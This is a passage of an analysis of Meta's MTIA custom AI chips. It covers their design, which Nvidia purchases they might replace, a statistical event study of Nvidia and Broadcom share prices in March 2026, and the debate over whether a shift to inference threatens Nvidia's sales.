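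Meta also described MTIA 450's bandwidth as "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products". Tom's Hardware took those products to be Nvidia's H100 and H200, which have bandwidths of 3.35 and 4.8 TB/s, according to the memory maker Micron. Both belong to an older generation, so the better comparison in March 2026 was with the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, an unofficial compilation by Alpha One Index, lists the B200 at 8.0 TB/s. MTIA 450 has 2.3 times that bandwidth, so Meta's claim holds, but MTIA 400 has only 15% more than the B200. MTIA 450 will arrive in early 2027, when Meta expects to be using Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, as well.

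### Chiplets, a shared rack and a new chip every six months

A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that does one part of a processor's job. The manufacturer joins several chiplets and the HBM in one package. MTIA 300 has one chiplet for computing and two for networking. MTIA 400 has two for computing, two for networking and one that connects to the server's main processor, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of Meta's talk at a chip conference in August. MTIA 500 divides the computing among four smaller chiplets.

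This design lets Meta's engineers improve one part and reuse the rest. It also lets Meta pay for the most advanced manufacturing only where it helps. In MTIA 300, for example, TSMC makes the computing chiplet on a 3-nanometre process and the networking chiplets on an older 5-nanometre one. The computing chiplet also has spare processing units, so a small manufacturing defect need not ruin it.

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also use the same chassis, rack and network. Each rack holds 72 chips, four to a tray, and Meta can liquid-cool it even in older data centres that lack their own liquid supply. MTIA 300 has a different layout, with groups of 16. TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) wrongly describes all four chips as sharing one rack, and wrongly calls them all "inference-focused".

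Meta wrote that each new generation can drop "into the same physical footprint". The floor space stays the same, but the chips draw more power. The chips in a full rack of MTIA 400s draw about 86 kilowatts, and 72 MTIA 500s would draw about 122 kilowatts. A data centre with no spare power or cooling could not upgrade every rack this way.

Meta plans to release a chip every six months or less, compared with what it says is the industry's usual interval of one to two years. XPU.pub puts the time from the start of a design to deployment at two years or more, so Meta must have several chips in development at once. An engineer who starts a chip today has to predict which models Meta will run in two years. Frequent small updates are meant to reduce the risk of guessing wrong, because a bad prediction then affects one generation for a few months.

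In March, Meta had little record of releasing chips at the pace it planned. It had introduced MTIA 200 nearly two years earlier, in April 2024. XPU.pub compared the roadmap to Intel's promise of five manufacturing generations in four years, which also followed a slow period. It wrote that MTIA had until then looked like "a vanity project".

Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They write that Meta changes its hardware plans so often that some suppliers prefer to concentrate on Amazon's or Google's designs. But they also report that Meta is keeping its existing chip architecture through a later chip, MTIA 600, and reusing an architecture makes a short interval between chips feasible. Meta was also still moving chips towards production that summer. *Meta to put AI chip into production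 in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026), published in July, described a company memo that gave a September production start date for one of them.

### Which Nvidia purchases the chips could replace

MTIA 300 competes with the GPUs that Meta would otherwise buy to train ranking and recommendation models. These models differ from language models in ways that favour a specialised chip. They store a list of numbers for each user, post or advertisement, in tables that can contain over 99% of the model's parameters. The tables are too large for one chip, so engineers spread them over many, and the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. MTIA 300 has separate circuits for this exchange, whereas a GPU uses the same circuits for communication and arithmetic, so each job slows the other.

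In August Meta (2026) published results for a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, running on 40 accelerators. Total communication time on MTIA 300 was 3.9 times shorter than on an equivalent GPU cluster. Meta did not name the GPU, and communication is only part of training. If communication took 30% of training time on GPUs, making it 3.9 times faster would speed up training by only about 29%. According to ServeTheHome, Meta told the August conference that MTIA 300 matched GPUs at a competitive total cost. That claim is more modest and probably a better guide to how readily the chip can replace GPUs.

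Meta's previous chip had already replaced GPUs in recommendation inference. In live tests, 24 MTIA 200 chips did about the same work as a server with eight Nvidia GPUs and cost less, according to XPU.pub. Each chip therefore did about a third of a GPU's work (*w* = 1/3 in the cost formula) and must have cost Meta less than a third as much, including its share of the server. The new opportunity with MTIA 300 is in training.

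Nvidia has sold Meta a lot of hardware intended for recommendation models. Ma and colleagues report that Meta bought all its GB200 systems, from the Blackwell generation, in a custom version with one GPU per central processor instead of the usual two. The extra processors and memory suited recommendation models but made the systems worse value for language models. Future purchases of this kind look the most likely to be lost to MTIA, although AMD may take some of them first. Meta has asked AMD for a cut-down version of its MI450 GPU for recommendation models.

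MTIA 400, 450 and 500 could replace GPUs that Meta buys to run generative models, such as those behind its assistant and image tools. MTIA 400 could also take over ranking and recommendation work. Not all of the lost sales would be Nvidia's, since Meta already used AMD GPUs for some generative inference. StorageReview's *Meta's MTIA Roadmap* notes that MTIA 450 and 500 will be the first large-scale test of Meta's inference-first approach in generative AI. As of March, Meta had not published a comparison of MTIA with GPUs on generative AI work.

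None of the four chips is meant to replace the GPUs that train large language models, though Meta left the possibility open. Meta wrote in its newsroom post that MTIA 400, 450 and 500 would be "capable of handling all workloads", but that it would mainly use them for generative inference into 2027. Its engineers hoped to "lay the groundwork" for generative training later. MarketBeat's *Why Meta's AI Chip Announcement Has Broadcom Investors Paying Attention* cited the lack of a dedicated training chip as support for the reports that Meta had shelved Olympus.

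Nvidia's sales to Meta for language-model training therefore looked the least threatened by MTIA. Ma and colleagues wrote that Meta's language-model researchers would "vastly prefer" Rubin to the cut-down AMD chip. Meta can also use its training GPUs to run models once newer GPUs take over the training, which limits the market for inference chips.

Meta calls its mix of suppliers a "portfolio approach". In the newsroom post, Meta wrote that no single chip could meet all its needs and that it would buy from "a range of industry leaders" while keeping MTIA "at the center" of its strategy. Its engineers were more cautious, writing that MTIA "has remained and will continue to be an important part" of Meta's infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* mistakenly applied those words to Broadcom. The distinction matters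 to Broadcom's shareholders because Meta could continue with MTIA and give Broadcom less of the work. Ma and colleagues write that Meta acquired the ability to manage the manufacturing and testing of its own chips when it bought the start-up Rivos.

MTIA's software makes it easier for Meta to mix chip suppliers. It works with PyTorch, the most common programming framework for AI, and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Meta says its developers can run the same model on GPUs and MTIA at the same time without rewriting it. Meta's chip team still has to write fast MTIA versions of important operations, but once it has, Meta can shift inference to whichever chip is cheaper or available sooner, including back to Nvidia's.

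## 11 to 16 March 2026: what the two share prices did

On the day Meta published its chip roadmap, Nvidia's shares rose 0.7% and Broadcom's fell 0.3%, both well within the range of an ordinary day. If investors had decided that the chips would shift sales from Nvidia to Broadcom, Nvidia's shares should have fallen and Broadcom's should have risen.

The closing prices and trading volumes (in millions of shares) below come from Stock Alarm's *NVDA* (2026) for Nvidia and *AVGO* (2026) for Broadcom.

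| Trading day | Nvidia close | Nvidia volume | Broadcom close | Broadcom volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | $184.77 | 179.1 | $342.58 | 29.5 |
| 11 March | $186.03 | 145.3 | $341.57 | 20.1 |
| 12 March | $183.14 | 155.8 | $335.97 | 22.0 |
| 13 March | $180.25 | 161.0 | $322.16 | 34.7 |
| 16 March | $183.22 | 217.3 | $324.92 | 31.4 |

### The test for 11 March

The news came out during trading hours, so the test starts with the moves on 11 March itself. From 21 January to 10 March there were 34 trading days, and over that period the daily changes had a standard deviation of 2.52% for Nvidia and 2.41% for Broadcom. Dividing the moves on 11 March by those figures gives:

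Nvidia: 0.68% ÷ 2.52% = 0.27 standard deviations

Broadcom: −0.29% ÷ 2.41% = −0.12 standard deviations

A move must be at least about 1.96 standard deviations, up or down, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nvidia's shares had moved by more than 0.68% on 29 of the 34 earlier days, and Broadcom's by more than 0.29% on 28.

Adjusting for the market changes the two returns little. The S&P 500 fell 5.68 points, or 0.08%, to 6,775.80, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 3/11/2026* (2026). Subtracting the index's return, which assumes a β of one, leaves abnormal returns of +0.77% for Nvidia and −0.21% for Broadcom. With the β of 1.22 in MarketBeat's *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Trading Down 1.6%*, Broadcom's abnormal return is −0.19%. A β of 2 for Nvidia, which is probably high, would make its abnormal return +0.85%.

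Removing the market's movement from the 34 earlier days as well would be stricter and would reduce the standard deviations, but it could not plausibly change the result. For a move of 0.77% to pass, Nvidia's standard deviation would have to drop from 2.52% to 0.39%, which would require the market to explain about 98% of the variance in Nvidia's daily returns.

Comparing the two shares with each other removes much of what affects all chip companies. Broadcom's return on 11 March was 0.98 percentage points lower than Nvidia's. Over the earlier 34 days, the gap between their returns had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so this difference was about half a standard deviation. It was again the opposite of what we would expect if Broadcom were gaining at Nvidia's expense.

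Nvidia's small gain probably had nothing to do with Meta. The shares opened at $185.91, already up 0.6%, half an hour before Bloomberg Law's story, and rose by less than 0.1% between the open and the close. A more likely reason for the early rise is Oracle, which rents out AI computing and buys a lot of Nvidia's GPUs. Oracle's shares jumped 9.2% that day after strong results, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Broadcom opened one cent above its previous close and then drifted down.

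Trading was quiet too. Nvidia's volume was its lowest since 19 February and 22% below its average for the 34 days. Broadcom's was its lowest since 23 February and 26% below average. Important news usually makes investors trade, partly because they disagree about what it means, so the low volumes suggest that few thought the roadmap called for changing their holdings. Meta's shares rose 0.1%, also on their lowest volume since 23 February, according to Stock Alarm's *META* (2026). Briefing.com's account of the day covered oil, inflation data, private credit and a food company's disappointing earnings, but not Meta's chips.

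### How large an effect the test could miss

The roadmap could still have changed what investors thought the two companies were worth, because the test would normally miss a move smaller than 1.96 standard deviations. For Nvidia, which was worth about $4.5 trillion, that is 4.9%, or roughly $220 billion. For Broadcom, which was worth about $1.6 trillion, it is 4.7%, or about $76 billion.

The test would detect a real effect equal to the threshold only about half the time, because random variation is as likely to shrink the observed move as to enlarge it. The next table gives the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, assuming daily returns are normally distributed with the standard deviations above.

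| True effect on the share price | Nvidia: value | Nvidia: chance of detection | Broadcom: value | Broadcom: chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $45 billion | 7% | $16 billion | 7% |
| 2.5% | $113 billion | 17% | $40 billion | 18% |
| 5% | $225 billion | 51% | $81 billion | 55% |
| 7% | $315 billion | 79% | $113 billion | 83% |

Suppose investors learned on 11 March that Meta's own chips would replace $10 billion of Nvidia's sales every year for five years. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would lose $37.5 billion of gross profit before tax, or about 0.8% of its value. The test would detect a loss of that size about 6% of the time, but it also gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, so it is close to useless for this question.

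Broadcom's threshold is about $16 a share, slightly more than the $15.24 it gained on 5 March. To reach the threshold, the roadmap alone would have had to move the share price more than Broadcom's results and forecasts did together.

Allowing for ordinary fluctuation, the effect on Nvidia's share price probably lay between −4.2% and +5.7%, and the effect on Broadcom's between −4.9% and +4.5%. The data are hard to reconcile with Meta's chips taking $250 billion off Nvidia's value that day, but are consistent with a loss of $50 billion.

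These figures depend on the days in the sample. On 6 February both shares rose by more than 7%, and each company had a large move on the day after its own results. Without those days, the standard deviations fall to about 2.0% for Nvidia and 1.9% for Broadcom, and both thresholds fall to about 3.8%. For Nvidia, a move of that size is still around $170 billion in market value.

### Oil and the fall on 12 March

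Adding 12 March to the test allows for slower reactions, but it also includes the effect of much larger news. The United States was at war with Iran, and reports of more attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz pushed crude oil up 10.2% to $95.72 a barrel, according to Briefing.com's update for 12 March. Investors expected higher oil prices to raise inflation and delay interest rate cuts. Higher rates tend to hurt the shares of fast-growing companies most, because they reduce the present value of profits years away.

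On 12 March, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 6,672.62 (AM 920 The Answer, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/12/2026*, 2026). Nvidia and Broadcom each fell 1.6%, and the drop in the whole market is enough to explain this. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, a common measure of chip shares, fell more than twice as much, by 3.4%. MarketBeat's automated alert about Broadcom's fall lists a higher AI forecast, new products and analysts' upgrades, none of which would make a share fall.

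Over the two days combined, Broadcom lost 1.9%, all of which the market's decline accounts for at a β of 1.22. Nvidia lost 0.9%, and its abnormal return ranged from +0.7% with a β of 1 to +2.3% with a β of 2. Nvidia's two-day standard deviation is about 3.6%, so the longer window doesn't show a reaction to Meta either.

### Broadcom's fall on 13 March

Broadcom's 4.1% drop on Friday 13 March was its largest daily fall since at least 20 January, and the only move in the days after the announcement that looks unusual. But it came two days after the announcement, and an ambitious roadmap from a customer would be expected to raise Broadcom's share price, not lower it.

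Part of Broadcom's fall was again due to the wider market. Shares opened higher that day as oil fell, then gave up their gains as oil rebounded to settle 3.0% higher, at $98.56. The technology sector went from a gain of more than 1% to a loss of 1.3%, according to Briefing.com's update at the close. Broadcom also reversed, but fell further: it opened 0.5% higher, was down 3.7% by Briefing.com's 3:05 p.m. update and closed near its low for the day. AMD lost 2.2% and Nvidia 1.6%. The semiconductor index still ended 0.1% higher because memory companies rose.

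Briefing.com gave no specific reason for Broadcom's fall. Munene (2026), in *Broadcom Stock Drops 4% Despite Record AI Revenue and Optimistic Forecast*, offered several:

- Software revenue of $6.8 billion was about $190 million below analysts' estimates, and the forecast for the next quarter was 1.7% too low.
- Gross margin had slipped to 77%, partly because custom accelerators earn less per dollar of sales.
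- The shares cost about 65 times earnings.
- Tan and the finance chief, Kirsten Spears, had sold shares.

None of this was new on 13 March. Broadcom had published its software revenue and margins on 4 March, and its shares rose 4.8% the next day. The price-earnings ratio was higher on 11 March, when the shares cost more. Spears sold 30,000 shares on 31 December, according to MarketBeat. Investors may have reassessed these facts on 13 March, but Munene's article gives no evidence that they did.

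Two other events may have played a part, though both explanations are guesses. *META Shares Slip Most In 4 Months After Reported AI Model Delay* (Suresh, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that Meta would delay its next AI model, code-named Avocado. Meta's shares fell 3.8%. A delay at a major customer could worry its chip suppliers, but that would not explain why Broadcom fell so much more than Nvidia. Nvidia's annual GTC conference was due to open on the Monday, and IBTimes Australia (2026) attributed Nvidia's decline to investors positioning themselves for it. IBTimes Australia expected announcements about inference chips, which might have made investors nervous about Broadcom's custom accelerators.

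The fall is of borderline statistical significance. It was 1.7 standard deviations, or 1.5 after subtracting the market's return. Leaving out 6 February and the day after Broadcom's results gives a smaller standard deviation. On that measure, the raw fall is 2.1 standard deviations, which is significant, but the market-adjusted fall is 1.8, which is not. Testing two shares on four days also carries up to a one-in-three probability of finding at least one "significant" move by chance alone.

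Micron's 5.1% gain that day is weak evidence that investors were reacting to Meta's roadmap. Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, which Meta's new chips need in large amounts, but Sandisk, which makes flash storage and not high-bandwidth memory, gained 6.9%.

### 16 March and two days for comparison

On Monday 16 March oil fell 5.4% and the S&P 500 recovered 1.0%, according to Briefing.com. In his opening speech at the Nvidia conference, Jensen Huang gave a much larger estimate of orders than a year earlier. Nvidia's shares rose as much as 4.8% during the day and closed 1.6% higher, on their heaviest volume since 27 February. The semiconductor index gained 2.0% and Broadcom rose 0.9%. From then on, any slow reaction to Meta's chips is mixed with investors' response to Nvidia's own plans.

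From the close on 10 March to the close on 16 March, Nvidia lost 0.8%, Broadcom 5.2% and the S&P 500 1.2%. Broadcom's loss was only slightly larger than the standard deviation of its four-day returns, which is about 4.8%, and most of the loss came on 13 March.

The last table adds 5 March, the day after Broadcom's results, and 15 April, when investors reacted to Broadcom's contract with Meta. The S&P 500's change on 5 March comes from Briefing.com, and its change on 15 April comes from *S&P 500 (SP500)* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The adjusted columns subtract the S&P 500's return and are then rounded.

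| Trading day | Main news | S&P 500 | Nvidia | Nvidia, adjusted | Broadcom | Broadcom, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Broadcom's results | −0.6% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| 11 March | Meta's roadmap; Oracle's results | −0.1% | +0.7% | +0.8% | −0.3% | −0.2% |
| 12 March | Oil up 10% | −1.5% | −1.6% | 0.0% | −1.6% | −0.1% |
| 13 March | Oil up again; Meta's model delay | −0.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% | −4.1% | −3.5% |
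| 16 March | Oil down; Nvidia's conference | +1.0% | +1.6% | +0.6% | +0.9% | −0.2% |
| 15 April | Meta's contract with Broadcom | +0.8% | +1.2% | +0.4% | +4.2% | +3.4% |

Broadcom's shares rose more than 4% on both added days, when investors had new figures for orders or revenue. The roadmap gave bandwidths and launch dates, which are harder to turn into a profit forecast. Nvidia beat the market slightly on both days, so its share price shows no sign that investors treated good news for Broadcom as bad news for Nvidia.

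## March 2026 commentary on Nvidia: does the shift to inference cost it sales?

Meta's roadmap revived an old argument about Nvidia. When Meta announced its second MTIA chip in April 2024, Sloan (2024), in *Meta and Google announce new in-house AI chips*, wrote of a "trillion-dollar question" for Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose 68% in fiscal 2026, to $194 billion, according to its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). By March 2026, however, AI companies were using more of their computing for inference, the job Meta designed most of its new chips for.

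The case for worry has four steps:

1. Inference is becoming most of AI computing.
2. Specialised chips can do inference better or more cheaply than GPUs.
3. Nvidia's largest customers can design such chips.
4. Nvidia will therefore sell fewer GPUs than it otherwise would, or have to charge less for them.

### Inference's share of AI computing

McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* (December 2025) forecasts that data centres' power demand will grow from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 in 2030 for inference, and from 23.1 to 62.2 for training. Inference would rise from just under half of AI computing to 60%, and at steady growth rates it would catch up with training in 2026.

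Other forecasters also see a shift to inference, but they date it differently. The property firm JLL thinks inference could overtake training in 2027. The research firm Futurum (2026) puts the change in 2025 and expects inference to take 71.7% of spending by 2030. But Futurum's forecast for total spending in 2030 is $149 billion, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026, so Futurum must be measuring a small part of the market.

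Deloitte put inference at half of all AI computing in 2025 and about two thirds in 2026. This was the estimate that commentators on Meta's chips were most likely to see, and Tech Brew's *Meta’s chip shot* repeated it the day after Meta's announcement. Deloitte's source was a January 2025 article by Rodrigo Liang, the head of SambaNova, a start-up that sells inference chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, but OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025. If research and development still had half of that capacity at the end of 2025, it had more than twice the computing that OpenAI had for all purposes a year earlier.

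This matters for Nvidia because training can grow fast even as its share of AI computing falls. McKinsey forecasts that training demand will grow 2.7-fold in five years. It also warns that more efficient chips and models, and limits on new power supply, could slow the growth of inference to between 4% and 7% a year. Inference would then reach only 25 to 29 gigawatts in 2030, less than half the forecast for training. So it is fairly certain that inference was about half of AI computing by 2026, but how far it will exceed training is much less certain.

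### Tan's case for chips built around a workload

On Broadcom's March earnings call, Hock Tan gave the technical argument for custom accelerators, which Billy Duberstein quoted at length in a 15 March Motley Fool article reprinted by J2T. Tan said GPUs are designed for dense matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large, full tables of numbers. A mixture-of-experts model creates less regular work because the system has to sort the tokens, send each one to the chips that hold the right experts, and do many smaller multiplications of uneven size.

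On a GPU, programmers handle this with kernels, small programs that run on the chip's general circuits. Tan said kernels were "not as effective as if you hard-coded it in silicon". He thought the same applied to inference, and that customers would eventually want one custom chip for training and another for inference. He said the roadmaps of all five of Broadcom's customers were moving in this direction.

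The engineering is reasonable, including the separate communication circuits in MTIA 300. But circuits cannot change after manufacture, whereas software can. According to Nvidia's transcript (2026), Jensen Huang said at the company's conference on 16 March that new software had raised the average output of the same Nvidia systems from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000. A custom chip can gain from better software too, but only within what its designers anticipated about two years earlier. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for work that is large and changes slowly. At Meta, ranking advertisements has fit that description and generative AI has not, although a chip with more memory bandwidth should help most language models whatever their exact design.

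Deloitte doubts that growth in inference will move most of the work to specialised chips. It expects sales of inference-optimised chips to rise from over $20 billion in 2025 to over $50 billion in 2026, compared with at least $200 billion for expensive general AI chips. It also expects the general chips to do most of the computing. If inference is two thirds of the total, much of it must still run on the kind of hardware Nvidia sells.

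One reason is that training and inference now overlap. Developers keep improving a model after its initial training, partly by having it generate answers and learn from them, and many models reason at length before they reply. Deloitte cites estimates that this later training takes 30 times as much computing as the initial training, and that long reasoning takes over 100 times as much as a simple reply. Those estimates come from an Nvidia blog post, so they should be treated as cautiously as SambaNova's. Still, a company that can't predict its mix of training and inference has a good reason to pay more for chips that do both.

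### How much of Nvidia's revenue the largest buyers control

Four of Nvidia's largest buyers had their own inference chips by March 2026. Besides Meta's, Tom's Hardware lists Amazon's Trainium3, Microsoft's Maia 200 and Google's Ironwood, which Google called its first TPU built specifically for inference. It also notes that Google's and Amazon's chips run some of the same software as MTIA, so it is becoming easier across the industry to move work off Nvidia's chips. However, Meta's cancelled Olympus project showed that a company designing its own chips may still not get good ones in large numbers.

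Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in February that hyperscalers accounted for just over half of its data-centre revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Huang said in March that the top five made up 60% of Nvidia's business. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, told SiliconANGLE that hyperscaler demand was as strong as ever, but that "the competitive picture is slowly shifting" as Meta bought from AMD and the cloud companies invested in their own chips.

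Not all of that 60% is equally exposed, because hyperscalers buy many GPUs to rent out, often to customers whose software already runs on Nvidia's chips. Huang stressed that Nvidia brings customers to the cloud companies. If half of the hyperscalers' purchases are for their own use and two thirds of that is inference, the exposed part is 60% × ½ × ⅔, or 20% of Nvidia's revenue, which would have been about $39 billion of its data-centre sales in fiscal 2026. Losing all of it would hurt, but at its recent pace of growth Nvidia would replace it in much less than a year. The exposure would be larger if hyperscalers persuaded their cloud customers to use custom chips too, as Google was doing with TPUs. Meta's chips do not add to that risk because Meta uses them only internally.

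### The reassuring case

Duberstein concluded that Nvidia's investors "shouldn't necessarily panic", arguing that Nvidia has a strong lead in training and that spending on training will keep growing. Duberstein also noted that Meta had ordered millions of Nvidia's GPUs a month before it published its roadmap, and argued that new inference chips should be "incremental and not displace Nvidia GPUs" because demand for AI computing is growing so fast.

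According to the disclosure under the article, Duberstein or Duberstein's clients owned shares in Broadcom and Meta. The Motley Fool owned shares in Meta and Nvidia and recommended all three companies. The article's conclusion that everyone can win suited all of those holdings. That is a reason to check the argument, though most people who write about these shares have some interest in them.

Gaurav Gupta, an analyst at Gartner, told Tech Brew that Meta's chips challenged Nvidia "to some extent", but that the market was growing enough to leave "plenty of opportunity for all". Finimize's *Meta’s Homegrown AI Chips Are Coming In A Rapid Cadence* (2026) called custom chips a "second supply chain" and predicted that Meta's spending would support its existing suppliers while competition built up slowly.

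Tom's Hardware expected buyers to divide the work, with custom chips taking large, predictable inference jobs and GPUs keeping training. Nvidia would then lose much of the inference market, which is growing faster than training. Tom's Hardware also wrote that hyperscalers had decided that paying extra for GPUs to run inference was "no longer financially sound". Meta's behaviour doesn't support a claim that strong, since its February agreement with Nvidia covered inference as well as training. Nvidia (2026) also named Meta among the developers looking to use its next-generation Rubin systems for both.

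Duberstein is right about training, but a lead in training does not protect sales of GPUs for inference. Meta's order is better evidence, because it shows that Meta's own chips were not about to replace Nvidia's. They may still have replaced some, since Meta might have ordered even more GPUs without MTIA.

### Testing "adds, does not displace"

Nvidia's revenue from AI chips is the size of the market multiplied by Nvidia's share of it. If the share falls from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the market growth that keeps revenue level is:

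required growth = *s*₀/*s*₁ − 1

If Nvidia's share falls from 85% to 70%, the market has to grow by 85/70 − 1, or 21%, for its sales to stay level. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Revenue grows more slowly because each unit of computing gets cheaper, but Nvidia's own 68% revenue growth suggests that the market can easily grow by 21%.

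Duberstein's prediction that GPU sales would not decline could be correct even if custom chips displaced some of Nvidia's sales. If the market grew by another 68% and Nvidia kept its 85% share, its data-centre revenue would rise from $194 billion to $325 billion. If its share fell to 70%, revenue would still rise by 38%, to $268 billion, but this would be $57 billion less than with a constant share.

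Custom chips would take no sales at all from Nvidia if it were already selling everything it could make, because buyers would be using their own chips to meet demand that Nvidia couldn't. Huang's description of the market in March fits this. He said that short-term rental prices for GPUs were soaring and that even Ampere, a generation Nvidia had begun shipping six years earlier, was getting more expensive to rent.

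A shortage makes the claim plausible for 2026, but once supply catches up, a company with its own working chip will have more freedom to cut GPU orders. Even during a shortage, custom chips compete with Nvidia's for TSMC's factory capacity and for HBM, so some of the chips that seem to add to supply may reduce the number Nvidia can make.

### Why the share price could fall while sales rise

Competition can reduce Nvidia's profit by pushing down prices. Fortune (2026) reported that investors had watched Nvidia's gross margin closely in its February results, and that Nvidia aimed to keep it in the mid-70s. The next table starts from a market share of 85% and adds a fall in gross margin from 75% to 65% to the calculation.

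| Nvidia's new share | Market growth needed for level revenue | Market growth needed for level gross profit at a 65% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 80% | 6% | 23% |
| 70% | 21% | 40% |
| 60% | 42% | 63% |
| 50% | 70% | 96% |

If Nvidia has a 70% share, the market now has to grow by 40% to keep the company's gross profit level, almost twice as much as before. A drop to a 65% margin would imply a serious price war. If Nvidia's costs stayed the same, its prices would have to fall by about 29%. If rivals cut their prices equally, the number of chips sold would have to rise by 96% for the market to grow by 40% in dollars.

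The share price also depends on what investors will pay for each dollar of expected profit. In March 2026 Nvidia traded at around $183, about 22 times the earnings per share that analysts expected over the next year (its forward price-earnings ratio). That implies expected earnings of about $8.30 a share. If those expectations rose by 20% but the ratio fell to 18, the shares would be worth about $180, slightly less than before.

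A ratio of 18 would not require a disaster. In the simplest valuation model, a company pays out all its earnings, which grow at a constant rate *g* forever, and investors require a return of *r*. Then:

price-earnings ratio = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*)

A ratio of 22 means that *r* − *g* is about 4.5%, and a ratio of 18 means that it is about 5.6%. Lowering expected long-run growth by about one percentage point is therefore enough to reduce the ratio from 22 to 18. No real company fits this model, and Nvidia fits it worse than most, but it shows why investors might sell today over chips that Meta won't use widely until 2027. But a ratio of 22 was modest for a company growing this fast, so investors had probably already allowed for some loss of market share or margin.

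### Nvidia's answer: the Groq deal

Nvidia had begun to respond before Meta published its roadmap. On 24 December 2025 the start-up Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis, and that its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, would join Nvidia with other staff. Groq continues as a separate company. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) reports that CNBC put the price at $20 billion and that investors had previously valued Groq at close to $7 billion.

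Nvidia's annual report gives a lower figure of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to TheEnergyMag. Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of this as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. Nvidia was evidently paying mostly for the team and what it hoped to do with them. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein thought Nvidia was using its financial strength to "maintain dominance in key areas" (quoted in Ranasinghe, 2025, *Nvidia Struck $20Bn Deal With Groq To License Its Tech*).

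Less than three months later, at the conference on 16 March, Huang presented the Groq 3 language processing unit (LPU). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit* (2026) describes it as a dedicated inference chip. An LPU keeps the model's weights in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor itself, so it avoids much of the wait for HBM. Software also schedules every calculation and data transfer in advance, so data arrives exactly when the chip needs it.

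LPUs gain this speed by giving up capacity. Each holds about 500 MB, compared with 288 GB for a Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion parameters at four bits each takes up 500 GB, which would fit in the memory of two Rubin GPUs but would fill about 1,000 LPUs, or four of Nvidia's 256-chip racks. Nvidia therefore combines the two, with GPUs processing the prompt. For each new token, the GPUs also do the part of the calculation that uses the stored conversation, while the LPUs do the part that uses most of the model's weights. Nvidia claimed up to 35 times more output per megawatt for very large models and planned to ship the racks in the second half of 2026.

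Huang explained why Nvidia needed a second kind of chip. He said that high total output and fast replies to each user were "enemies of each other" in chip design, and that Nvidia's standard GPU rack "runs out of steam" for services that need around 1,000 tokens per second. Nvidia wrote in a summary of the conference that "Inference is no longer monolithic". With these statements, Nvidia conceded the second step of the worried case, at least for very fast inference. Duberstein had already written that the Groq deal might show that Nvidia saw demand for chips other than GPUs.

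But Nvidia intends to make those sales itself, and to sell GPUs as well. Huang suggested adding LPUs to about 25% of a data centre if much of its work was coding or other valuable tasks that need speed. He suggested that a company that mostly needed high total output buy only Rubin systems.

That advice suggests the Groq deal has little to do with Meta's chips. Huang divided the market into tiers, from free services that produce tokens slowly and in bulk to premium ones that might charge $150 per million tokens, and LPUs are meant for the premium end. Meta's assistant is free and funded by advertising, so most of the company's inference probably belongs at the low end, where Huang still recommended GPUs and MTIA has to compete on cost.

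### Nvidia's answer: cost per token and a trillion dollars of demand

For that part of the market, Huang argued that a cheaper chip can cost the buyer more overall, and that with the wrong design, "even if it's free, it's not cheap enough". A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion over 15 years before the owner installs any computers, and an inefficient chip wastes that spending.

The argument is right in principle, but the building's cost is spread over 15 years. Suppose Nvidia's equipment for one gigawatt costs $40 billion and lasts five years. The building costs about $13 billion over that time, for a total of $53 billion. If custom equipment costs $20 billion, the figure Rasgon used for Broadcom's products, the total is $33 billion, and the custom chips are cheaper per token if they produce at least 63% as many tokens as Nvidia's. Free chips would need to produce only 25% as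 many. Electricity costs and a shortage of power would both raise these thresholds. Huang said that Nvidia's cost per token was the lowest in the world, but the large gains he cited in the speech were over Nvidia's own earlier chips, not MTIA.

Huang also said that recommendation systems, MTIA's strongest area, were moving towards large language models, which suit GPUs. If so, MTIA could lose part of its advantage in ranking, though Meta designed MTIA 400 to handle both kinds of model.

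The order figures were harder to dismiss. Huang said that a year earlier Nvidia had seen $500 billion of "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" for its Blackwell and Rubin generations through 2026, and now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Makes Trillion-Dollar Forecast at Annual Product Expo* (2026) treated this as a sales forecast. The new figure covers an extra year, so it does not imply that annual demand had doubled, and not all of it is firm orders. Even so, it leaves up to $500 billion for 2027, over two and a half times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026. Some of that $500 billion belongs to 2026, because Nvidia had said in February that it expected to exceed the earlier figure.

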